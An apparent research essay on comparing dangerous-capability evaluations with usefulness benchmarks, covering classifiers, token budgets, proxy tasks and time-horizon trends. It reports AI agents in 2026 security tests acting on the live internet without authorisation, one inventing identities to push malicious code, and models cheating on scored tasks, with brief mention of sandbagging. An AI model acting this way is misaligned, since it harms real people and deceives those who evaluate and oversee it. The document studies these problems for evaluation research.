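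Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of coding tasks and 60% of a set of hacking tasks. If classifiers block half of the hacking runs that would have succeeded, the released version scores 60% on coding and 30% on hacking. The next model can solve 80% of both sets, but its developer's stricter classifiers block three quarters of the hacking runs that would have succeeded, so it scores 80% on coding and 20% on hacking. A reader who saw only these scores might think the new model was less capable at hacking, although the classifiers caused the whole decline.

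The lower score is a reasonable starting point for estimating what a member of the public can do with the released product, although a determined user may find a way around the safeguards. The score without safeguards is more relevant for estimating what a thief who has stolen the model, or an employee with internal access, could do. It is also the one to compare with coding ability, because it comes closest to measuring the model alone.

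Britain's AISI can test models without these safeguards because developers treat it as a trusted partner. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute switched off the developers' cyber classifiers for its hacking tests and gave the models open internet access, as a capable human attacker would have. AISI describes such settings as common practice in advanced AI evaluations. Evaluators with access only to the public version may get much lower hacking scores from the same model. Even a test without safeguards would understate a model's ability if the model deliberately underperformed.

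### Limited time and limited interfaces

The projects from 2024 suggest what outside evaluators can miss when they have only a short time with a model before its release. Palisade's InterCode-CTF score rose steadily over several weeks as the team improved its scaffold. Project Zero had been developing Naptime since mid-2023, about a year before it published the results. A team with a week of access can reuse software from earlier evaluations, but it has little time to adapt it to how a new model behaves.

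The interface evaluators use to reach the model can also change the result. METR had to test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max through an interface that could not return several answers to one request. METR's scaffold therefore used more tokens for each action, so METR raised the budget to 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest it had used until then. With a smaller budget, the interface could have lowered the measured horizon, although tokens beyond the first 5 million turned out to add only a little.

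Developers have much more time with their own models than outside evaluators do, and can rerun a benchmark whenever they improve the scaffold. Better access for outsiders would reduce this imbalance but would not necessarily raise danger scores, because an evaluator with more time and information can also discover that a worrying result was mistaken.

### Testing pauses and internet controls in 2026

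In the summer of 2026, the permissive conditions that AISI used to measure maximum ability led to a security incident. AISI carried out 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

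AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools for the task. It discovered the activity on 28 July, stopped all related evaluations, and then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most evaluation work could resume. AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, and had begun monitoring runs as they happen and reassessing how it designs its tests. Staff now have to justify internet access for each cyber evaluation instead of granting it by default.

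Anthropic also paused cyber evaluations after Claude models reached the internet and other systems during security tests. It disclosed three such incidents on 30 July and attributed them to a misconfigured test environment run by another organisation. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that the pause lasted several weeks for external evaluations of unreleased models and was brief for internal ones. Anthropic had resumed the external tests by 31 August.

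These pauses reduced the time available for danger testing. If a developer released a model soon after a pause, outsiders might have had less time than usual to test how well it could hack, while the developer kept working on its coding ability.

The new controls may also make hacking scores from before and after the summer harder to compare. An agent that can no longer download a tool may fail a task it would previously have completed, unless the testers install the tool in advance. AISI says it wants to keep the realism these tests need. It could measure the effect of the controls by running one model on the same tasks under the old and new ones, if the tasks can be run safely under the old ones.

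Anthropic's new safeguards could also affect scores. The company built a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it, or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Hacking normally involves probing systems, so a false alarm could end a legitimate run. That run would count as a failure unless the testers noticed and repeated it. Coding tasks involve much less probing, so they should set off fewer false alarms.

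In October, Anthropic extended its restrictions beyond cyber tests. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts internet access for internal AI agent tests*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the company removed live internet access from all internal evaluations of its agents until it is confident it can control and track what the agents do. It planned to move some evaluations offline and drop others. The restriction also affects tests of useful skills, especially web research, so Anthropic's internal usefulness scores may now also be too low on some tasks.

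## Task design and scoring

A model's scores on coding and danger evaluations may not be comparable even when testers use the same token budget, the same number of attempts and equally good scaffolds, because the tasks differ in kind. A typical coding task is a complete job, such as repairing a bug, that a program can check. Testers can't set a complete harmful task, since that would mean attacking a real company or making a real pathogen. Danger evaluations therefore often use proxies, such as multiple-choice questions about virology or a hacking puzzle with one planted flaw.

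### What a proxy can show

A low score on a proxy is reassuring only if a model that fails the proxy would also fail at the dangerous act. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list this among the assumptions developers should state and defend when they use tests to argue that a model is safe. If the model could cause the harm by another route, failing the test shows little. They think evaluators may be able to justify the assumption for human attackers if they understand the field as well as the attackers do. They don't see how to justify it for AI systems acting on their own, which might find routes no human would consider.

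A proxy can make a model look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer. A high score is alarming only if the tested skill is enough for the dangerous act, and often that skill is only one of several the act requires.

AISI's Cooling Tower test simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested failed it, but the model got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that came before the industrial part. AISI therefore cautioned that the result did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

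### Ten points on two scales

Even two tests made of complete tasks can have very different scales. Suppose a coding benchmark has 100 tasks that take a human between 1 minute and about 17 hours, a range of ten doublings with ten tasks in each. A hacking benchmark also has 100 tasks, but they take between 1 and 4 hours, a range of two doublings with fifty tasks in each. If a model solves every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, ten more points on the coding benchmark mean its time horizon has doubled, while ten more points on the hacking benchmark mean its horizon has grown by about 15%.

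Multiple-choice tests also distort scores, because guessing earns points. With four options per question, a model that can solve 60% of the questions and picks at random on the rest scores 70% on average. To average 80%, it has to solve about 73%.

The practical value of a ten-point gain also depends on the starting success rate. If a project has five steps that must all succeed, raising the chance of success at each step from 30% to 40% raises the chance of finishing from 0.2% to 1%. Raising it from 70% to 80% at each step raises the chance of finishing from 17% to 33%. The second gain is smaller in relative terms, but it makes the project realistic, while the first leaves it very unlikely to be finished.

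### Question format

The form of a question can also change the score. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models 220 questions in two forms, multiple choice and open-ended. Each model answered both forms directly and through a scaffold that gave the whole question to three copies of the model and combined their answers, which produced 4,400 results.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Written answer | Difference (points) |
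|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (resisting pressure to agree with the user) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (avoiding social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI models | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The format changed which model ranked first. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best in the multiple-choice version, scoring 57.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best in the written version, scoring 75.0% to GPT-5.2's 60.0%.

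Some of these differences may come from the scoring. A program read the multiple-choice answers, while another language model judged the written ones, and the two methods may not be equally strict. Gringras therefore attributes the differences to the whole measurement procedure and does not claim that models are safer when they write their own answers.

The first three benchmarks measure how well a model behaves, not how much harm it could help someone do, and the study did not test knowledge of weapons. MMLU is the closest of the five to a written biology test because it also measures knowledge, and the models did better on it when they could see the answer options. If the same is true of hazardous knowledge, multiple-choice tests overstate what a model would tell someone who asks an open question. But the evidence for this is thin, because the comparison used only 50 general questions,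 and three of them referred to answer options that the written version had removed. Without those three, the gap for direct answers fell from 8.8 points to 6.0.

A scaffold can change a question's format without the tester noticing. Gringras's main experiment covered 60,112 scored answers from six models. One scaffold split each question into parts and gave them to separate copies of the model, usually without the answer options. This lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points, while two other scaffolds changed it by less than one point. On a sample from two of the benchmarks, putting the options back recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models and none of it for a fifth model.

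### A laboratory trial with novices

A model that answers biology questions well may still give little help with laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and about half, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

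The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 people without it (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the much lower rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

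Other measures looked better for AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results in an analysis they added after the trial, and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have lowered people's chances slightly or more than doubled them, but a tenfold effect is very unlikely.

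Leading models already outperformed experts on some written biology tests, but those tests appear to have overstated how much the models could help a novice. Written answers are a poor way to teach manual skills, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

Some of the gap may come from poor elicitation by the participants. They had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture, so heavier use alone would probably not have closed the gap. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

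The trial also tested older models. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and received GPT-5 only about two weeks before the end. The results appeared in February 2026. By that summer, researchers were testing Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol on software and research tasks, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. Testers can rerun a coding benchmark within days of a new release, but a laboratory trial requires months of recruitment, bench work and analysis. A reader who compares this trial with a current coding leaderboard is therefore comparing the danger of mid-2025 models with the usefulness of models about a year newer.

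How much this matters depends on how fast the ability is growing. If it doubled every six months, a year-old result would understate it by a factor of four. The trial gives no growth rate for laboratory help, because it covers only one generation of models. But Hong and colleagues report that newer systems built for biology make far fewer errors in sequence analysis, so at least one obstacle the participants faced may have shrunk.

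### Tests that make attacks easier

Hacking tests are closer to the real act than biology questions are, but they often leave out obstacles that an attacker would face. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, which each test one skill in isolation. The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack that the model completed in 3 of 10 attempts, requires combining many skills. Even in that test, AISI gave the model network access at the start and left out defenders and penalties for setting off alarms.

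AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once someone had gained access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. An invented alarm rate illustrates how much defenders might matter. If each of the 32 steps carried a 5% risk of an alarm that ended the attack, only about 19% of otherwise successful attacks would get through, and a completion rate of 30% would fall to about 6%. A model that knew about the alarms might choose quieter methods.

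Leaving defenders out of a danger evaluation inflates its score. Coding benchmarks also simplify real work, but their scores aren't inflated in this way because no one tries to stop a programmer from fixing a bug.

Telling a model whether its answer is correct can inflate its score on a capability benchmark or a danger evaluation, and the hacking runs in AISI's June study always included this feedback. The feedback is realistic when the goal is to break into a system, but less so when it is to steal a particular secret, since a thief may not know whether a stolen file is the right one.

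### Research with and without a clear score

Usefulness tests have the same difficulty with proxies, especially for research. A program can check whether a new training method raises a benchmark score, but it is much harder to check automatically whether an experiment answers an important question.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on its own tokens and separate credit for running experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

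The agents did all the engineering the research required. They surveyed the literature, fixed faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' first attempts, but abandoned them after small, inconclusive tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

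A larger token budget would probably not have helped, because both agents left more than half of theirs unspent. They stopped even though the AI reviewer built into their scaffold had never accepted a draft. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. That agent made many of the same mistakes but spent its entire $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

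Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They also tested agents working almost entirely alone. A researcher who checked the work after five hours could have told the agent to keep exploring, so the rejections may understate how useful the same model would be to a research team.

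An Anthropic study from August reached a much more favourable result with the same model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Opus 4.8 agents look for ways to reduce ten known problems in AI models, such as deception and sycophancy. Public benchmarks exist for all ten, so an agent could propose a method, train a small model with it for about 30 minutes, see the score and try again. For every problem, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

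Twenty-eight experienced human researchers also submitted ideas for seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the humans had at most eight hours each and could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. If all 150 methods were equally good and the noise had a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner would score about 5 points above its true value. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison with humans. They also say that their findings may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to grade.

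The two studies used the same model, so much of the difference between their results probably comes from the tasks. Choosing different tests can easily lead to opposite conclusions about proportionality. Comparing a 73% success rate on expert hacking puzzles with a research result of two rejected papers makes danger look far ahead of usefulness, while comparing the success of Anthropic's agents with the laboratory trial does the opposite. In both comparisons, the side that looks stronger was tested on tasks that a computer can score quickly, which are also the tasks that developers find easiest to train on.

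### Cheating and ceilings

Models can cheat on tasks that are scored automatically. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods their agents proposed (2.4%). In 26 of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the 39 were among the methods the study reported as its best, so the cheating had little effect on the conclusions.

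It had a very large effect when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. It normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole, but it also calculated the 50% time horizon in two other ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon |
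|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, whereas a token budget 20 times as large lengthened the hacking horizons described earlier by a factor of only 6 or 7. The middle figure leaves out the runs with cheating, but Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that this also removed data from some of the most informative tasks. According to R&D World, the middle figure's confidence interval runs from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, and METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

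How to score a model that cheats depends on what the score is for. A program that only fools the tests is useless to a customer, so it is fair to count it as a failure. That rule may be too strict if the score is meant to estimate ability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to do the work honestly. The choice is harder in hacking tests. A model that finds a way into the target that the testers had not planned has shown real hacking skill, but one that copies the answer from a file the testers exposed by mistake has shown much less about its ability to attack the target. A coding score that excludes every shortcut is therefore not comparable with a hacking score that counts every hidden text the model finds.

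The two higher figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are also far beyond what METR's tasks can measure. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks are designed to take a human 16 hours or more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had said that much longer tasks were necessary, because most of the tasks used to estimate its original time horizons took human contractors 8 hours or less. Once a model can solve nearly all the shorter tasks, its estimated horizon depends on its results on the few longer ones.

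GPT-6 Astra caused a similar problem on another set of tasks, which measures what a model can do without first reasoning in writing. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the model solved nearly all the tasks. The post therefore gives only a rough range for the model's 50% time horizon, between 8 minutes and an hour.

When tasks are too easy, the strongest models all score near the maximum, so the scores no longer show growth among them. If the coding tasks become too easy before the hacking tasks do, dangerous capabilities will appear to catch up with useful ones even if both continue to grow at the same rate. Tasks that are too hard also hide growth. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles before April 2025, so until then the results could not show which models were getting close.

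AISI expects that undefended networks will soon be so easy that they no longer distinguish between the best models, and it plans to build simulated networks with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Scores on the new networks will probably be lower at first because the test is harder.

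## A worked case: are cyber and software ability growing at the same rate?

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, compares growth in hacking ability with growth in software ability. AISI estimated that the 80% time horizon of leading models on its narrow hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when reasoning models emerged. It then fitted a trend to METR's software results at the same success rate, got a doubling time of 4.2 months, and called the two rates close.

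AISI cited METR's data only as further evidence of rapid progress. It did not conclude from the similar doubling times that the growth version of proportionality holds. If both horizons double at about the same rate, the ratio between them hardly changes, and a laboratory could use its coding results to predict how well its next model will hack. But even taken at face value, the two rates change that ratio over time. Doubling every 4.7 months for two years lengthens a horizon about 34-fold, while doubling every 4.2 months lengthens it about 53-fold.

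The estimate of the cyber rate was also unstable. In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, but by February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. Compared with a software doubling time of about 4 months, the November estimate implied that cyber ability was growing half as fast as software ability. Leaving out any single model changes the February estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

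### How the two tests differed

METR (2026) described its current software tasks in January, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it runs them. The table compares METR's test conditions with AISI's.

| | AISI, hacking | METR, software |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per attempt | 2.5 million for every model | 8 million for Claude Opus 4.5, 16 million for GPT-5 |
| Scaffold | A simple one | Chosen for each model, usually ReAct or Triframe |
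| Human times | Timings for over a third of tasks, expert estimates for the rest | Timings for most tasks, estimates or quality-testing times for the rest |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 6, with few human timings | 31, with human timings for 5 |
| Upper limit | Longest task takes 12 hours | Results unreliable above 16 hours |
| Models in the trend | Leading models since late 2024 | Leading models since o1-preview, a slightly different selection |

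A difference that affects every model equally doesn't change the growth rate, so the important differences are those that affect old and new models unequally. The token budget is probably one of them. AISI held it fixed, while METR used different budgets for different models and checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens. AISI therefore measured growth in what models can do on a tight budget, while METR tried to measure it with enough tokens.

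The choice of tasks can also change the estimated growth rate. When METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The two estimates used slightly different sets of models, but METR thinks the new tasks probably reflect a slightly different trend. That 34-day drop is more than twice the gap of about 15 days between AISI's cyber and software doubling times.

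Errors in the human times matter most if they affect mainly the long tasks. Suppose experts estimated the long hacking tasks at twice their true length and got the short ones right. The newest models, whose horizons depend on the long tasks, would appear to have gained one extra doubling. Over 16 months, a doubling time of 4.7 months means 3.4 doublings. Without the extra one, there would be 2.4, and the doubling time would be about 6.7 months.

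The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data and finds that human time predicts AI difficulty well overall, but with a notable kink between 2 and 30 minutes. AISI puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% hacking horizon at 16 minutes, and the 80% software horizons of many models from 2024 and 2025 probably fall in this range too. Part of the software trend may therefore reflect the kink, though hacking tasks may not show the same pattern.

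METR's suite includes some cybersecurity tasks, so the two rates are not fully independent. If hacking ability had grown much faster than the rest, those tasks would have raised the "software" rate too, making the gap look smaller.

### Why AISI limits the budget

AISI says that its low limit of 2.5 million tokens understates what the models can do. It keeps the limit so that results remain comparable over time and so that it can calculate a horizon at all.

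To find an 80% horizon, testers fit a curve of success rate against task length and find the length at which it drops to 80%. If a model solves almost every task, the curve never drops that far within the range of the tasks, and testers can't tell from the data where it would. AISI says this happens without the token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with 2.5 million tokens, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

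The token limit therefore creates some of the failures that AISI needs for its estimate. This is a reasonable way to track progress with a limited set of tasks, but it means a new model can get a longer horizon either by being better at hacking or by needing fewer tokens for the same work. Token efficiency matters less in METR's software trend because METR's budgets are larger.

### The cyber trend at a larger budget

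In July 2026, AISI estimated that the cyber trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. For example, a horizon that doubled every 80 days at the smaller budget would double every 50 days at the larger one.

This also means that newer models gain more from extra tokens. In 240 days, the horizon in this example would grow 8-fold at the smaller budget and about 28-fold at the larger one. If the larger budget doubled the oldest model's horizon, it would make the newest model's about seven times as long. That matches AISI's estimates for the most capable models of roughly 2 hours at the smaller budget and 14 hours at the larger one.

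The 14-hour estimate is longer than any task in the suite that AISI described in May, so unless AISI has since added longer tasks, it is partly an extrapolation. AISI used a penalised fit, which discourages extreme curves and so can give a finite horizon even when a model rarely fails. The 2-hour estimate is also a little puzzling, because AISI reported in May that Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time with 2.5 million tokens. Perhaps the models failed enough of the shorter tasks to lower the estimate, or AISI changed its tasks or fitting method between the two posts.

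The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 67 to 91 days at the smaller budget and 40 to 50 days at the larger one. The main text of AISI's post states only that the trend is 60% steeper at the larger budget. Dividing 67 and 91 by 1.6 gives about 42 and 57 days, so the two sources roughly agree, although the midpoints of The Decoder's ranges, 79 and 45 days, imply a trend about 75% steeper. AISI's figure is the better one to use because The Decoder does not explain what its ranges represent.

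### Why the periods have to match

Dividing AISI's earlier doubling time of 4.7 months by 1.6 doesn't give a reliable doubling time for hacking ability at 50 million tokens, because the two figures cover different periods. The 4.7 months come from models released between late 2024 and February 2026, while the 60% comes from the year before July 2026, which includes several much stronger models. The trend at 2.5 million tokens had already become much steeper, so the division gives too long a doubling time. Its result of 2.9 months, or about 89 days, is within The Decoder's range for the 2.5-million-token budget.

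Software rates also depend on the period. In January, METR estimated that the 50% software horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Comparing rates from different periods can make either ability seem to be growing faster. Comparing METR's 89 days for software with AISI's 4.7 months (143 days) for hacking would suggest that software ability was growing much faster, but this comparison also mixes two success rates. Comparing AISI's 4.2 months (128 days) for software with 40 to 50 days for hacking would suggest that hacking ability was growing almost three times as fast.

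Overall AI progress may have accelerated during this time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's internal test scores began to rise faster around October 2025. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If METR is right, trends in both software and hacking will be steeper when fitted to the past year than when they start in 2024.

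A newer software figure does not solve the problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, or about 110 days, and says that METR added much longer tasks. That is slower than The Decoder's cyber figures at either budget, but the comparison is fair only if METR's trend covers the same year as AISI's and the budgets match.

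### Which explanation fits best

AISI's two cyber trends are strong evidence that the token budget affects measured growth. On the same kind of tasks, measured growth was about 60% higher with a larger budget. The original gap between hacking and software was only about 12%, so a mismatch in budgets could easily hide or create a gap of that size.

Software growth might also look faster with more tokens, but two earlier results suggest that it would change less than cyber growth. Newer models tended to gain more from extra tokens than older ones did, but this pattern was much more consistent on AISI's hacking challenges than on SWE-Bench Pro. Quadrupling METR's token budget for Opus 4.5 also barely changed its time horizon. Hacking ability may therefore really be growing faster than software ability when both are tested with ample budgets. But the first result rests on few models, and METR's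 check covers only one, from 2025. The newest models, which most influence the cyber trend at 50 million tokens, might also benefit from larger budgets on long software tasks.

The effect of a larger budget depends on the task, even within cybersecurity. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that a larger budget raised success on Cybench, an attack benchmark, but brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, a defensive one. A larger budget might therefore affect software tasks that reward long exploration the way it affects AISI's hacking tasks, but this might not hold for short repairs.

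Cyber estimates from different groups also disagree. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, using a 50% success rate and a budget of 2 million tokens. That is one month longer than AISI's 4.7 months, and twice the difference between AISI's cyber and software doubling times. Lyptus also found that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget rose from 2 million to 10 million tokens. This is an elasticity of about 0.76, close to the earlier estimate of 0.65 from AISI's data.

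Developers have recently trained models in cybersecurity, which may explain some of the faster growth at both budgets. This training would explain the difference between the budgets only if it also taught models to make better use of long attempts. That is plausible, since it could teach a model to recover from failed attacks, but AISI's figures do not separate the effects of cybersecurity training from those of general improvement.

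All of these explanations are harder to test with so few models. The Decoder names five in AISI's July charts: GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.5. One or two strong recent models can therefore determine much of the slope. In May AISI was unsure whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

Later results make an isolated jump less likely. In December, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quoted AISI as calling progress since April "striking", with no evidence that it would slow down. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both broken into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, where GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every run. This is a clear advance in hacking, but success on one network is not enough to estimate a doubling time, and it does not show how much software ability grew over the same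 months.

The match between 4.7 and 4.2 months therefore does not show that the two abilities grow in proportion. The steeper cyber trend does not show the opposite either, because the software trend might steepen just as much under the same conditions.

### The measurement that would decide it

Testers could settle the question by running the same models on both hacking and software tasks at the same token budgets, such as 2.5 million, 10 million and 50 million. They would calculate each model's 80% horizon at each budget and fit both trends to the same release dates. If the software trend also became about 60% steeper between the smallest and largest budgets, the extra tokens would not have changed the relative growth of the two abilities. If the software trend hardly changed, the larger budgets would have increased hacking's growth rate relative to software's. Testers could then compare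 the doubling times at each budget to see which ability was growing faster.

Testers could do much of this without separate runs at every budget, because they can read the scores at smaller budgets off one long run, as McFadyen and colleagues did. *Beyond Success Rate* recommends this kind of comparison. AISI used a similar method for its horizons, and METR has drawn effort curves this way too. However, in METR's test of Claude Code and Codex, the models could see how many tokens they had left. A model with 16 million tokens may use them less sparingly than one that knows it has only 2.5 million, so testers would still need a few runs with real limits as a check.

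The largest budget may also have to be well above 50 million tokens. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. A limit of 50 million would have stopped at least half of those runs before they finished. The tasks would have to be harder as well, and hard tasks take a long time to build. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

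## How to make the comparison fair

Running the same models on research tasks and dangerous tasks with the same token budgets would remove one large distortion. But equal tokens are only one kind of equal effort, so the comparison could still be unfair in other ways.

### Three meanings of equal effort

Equal effort can mean giving capability benchmarks and danger evaluations the same resources: the same scaffold and the same number of tokens, attempts and engineering hours. The result shows how much ability a given amount of effort brings out in each domain.

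Testers can also make the comparison fair by adding effort on both the capability benchmark and the danger evaluation until more effort barely improves either result, even if one needs ten times as much as the other. The results then show the most that the testers' techniques can get from the model, so they are the best basis for studying how closely the two abilities are linked.

Equal elicitation effort can also mean equally realistic effort. The research tasks get the effort a research team would make, and the dangerous tasks get the effort a particular attacker would make. The result shows what people are likely to achieve in practice.

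These can give opposite answers for a single model, as in this invented example:

| Tokens per attempt | Research horizon | Hacking horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| 10 million | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 50 million | 8 hours | 16 hours |
| 250 million | 8 hours | 16 hours |

The research horizon is twice the hacking horizon when each task gets 2 million tokens, but only half the hacking horizon once both have plateaued. If a laboratory spends 10 million tokens on a research task and a petty criminal can afford only 2 million for an attack, the research horizon is four times the hacking horizon.

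Which comparison is realistic depends on the attacker. AISI uses elicitation experiments partly to model attackers who differ in their skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and computing power. Someone who knows little biology may write poor prompts and overlook wrong answers, however many tokens they have. Testers don't need to choose one attacker's token budget in advance, because a long run also shows the score at every smaller budget. McFadyen and colleagues consider scores at both large and small budgets useful, because they show what groups with many resources and people with few could achieve.

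A laboratory that wants more alignment research from its current model most needs the realistic comparison, in which the attacker is a thief or a malicious employee. A comparison with equal resources, run at several budgets, is better for forecasting its next few models because the laboratory can repeat it in the same way for each release.

Budgets can be equal across the two domains and still vary with the length of the task. In an example protocol, METR (2024) suggests letting the model spend at least twice what it would cost to pay a person for the same work. If a skilled person earns $100 an hour, a one-hour task gets at least $200 and a ten-hour task at least $2,000. Applying this rule to both domains would give tasks of the same length the same budget and avoid cutting off the longest tasks first. These budgets are far larger than what evaluators currently spend. In AISI's March 2026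 hacking tests, for example, no run cost more than $60.

### Matching the model and the tasks

Both tests have to use the same version of the model, with the same safeguards switched on or off. Two versions can share a name and still perform differently. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and one completed The Last Ones twice as often as the other.

The tasks in the capability benchmark and the danger evaluation should take humans about the same time, and testers should measure that time in the same way for both. The tasks should also be equally easy to check, since extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work. For example, if a model learns at once whether a break-in worked but gets no feedback on its research, a larger token budget will probably help more with the hacking, even if the model is equally good at both.

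A capture-the-flag challenge is a reasonable match for a research task with a measurable goal, such as making a training program run faster, because a computer can score both. Choosing an important research question has no obvious counterpart among hacking challenges. Matching the tasks makes the comparison fairer but leaves out some of the most valuable research, so the result applies only to research that a computer can score.

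*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that tasks suited to benchmarks are also suited to training. If developers have trained a model on many tasks like those in the research set and few like those in the hacking set, matching the two sets for length and feedback won't remove the model's advantage on the research tasks.

Testers also need to weight the tasks in the same way. METR's protocol sorts tasks into levels, each covering tasks four times as long as the level below, and gives each level the same total weight. The score is:

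L = sum of the average success rates at all levels

H = 4^L / 60 hours

Suppose a model solves all tasks that take 1 to 4 minutes, 94% of those at the next level, then 80%, 50% and 10% at the three levels after that, and nothing longer. L is then 3.34, and H is about 1.7 hours. Adding fifty more easy tasks to one level would raise a plain percentage but change the expected score little. So if both domains have tasks at every level, a test won't look easier just because it has many short tasks.

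### Practice tasks and repairs

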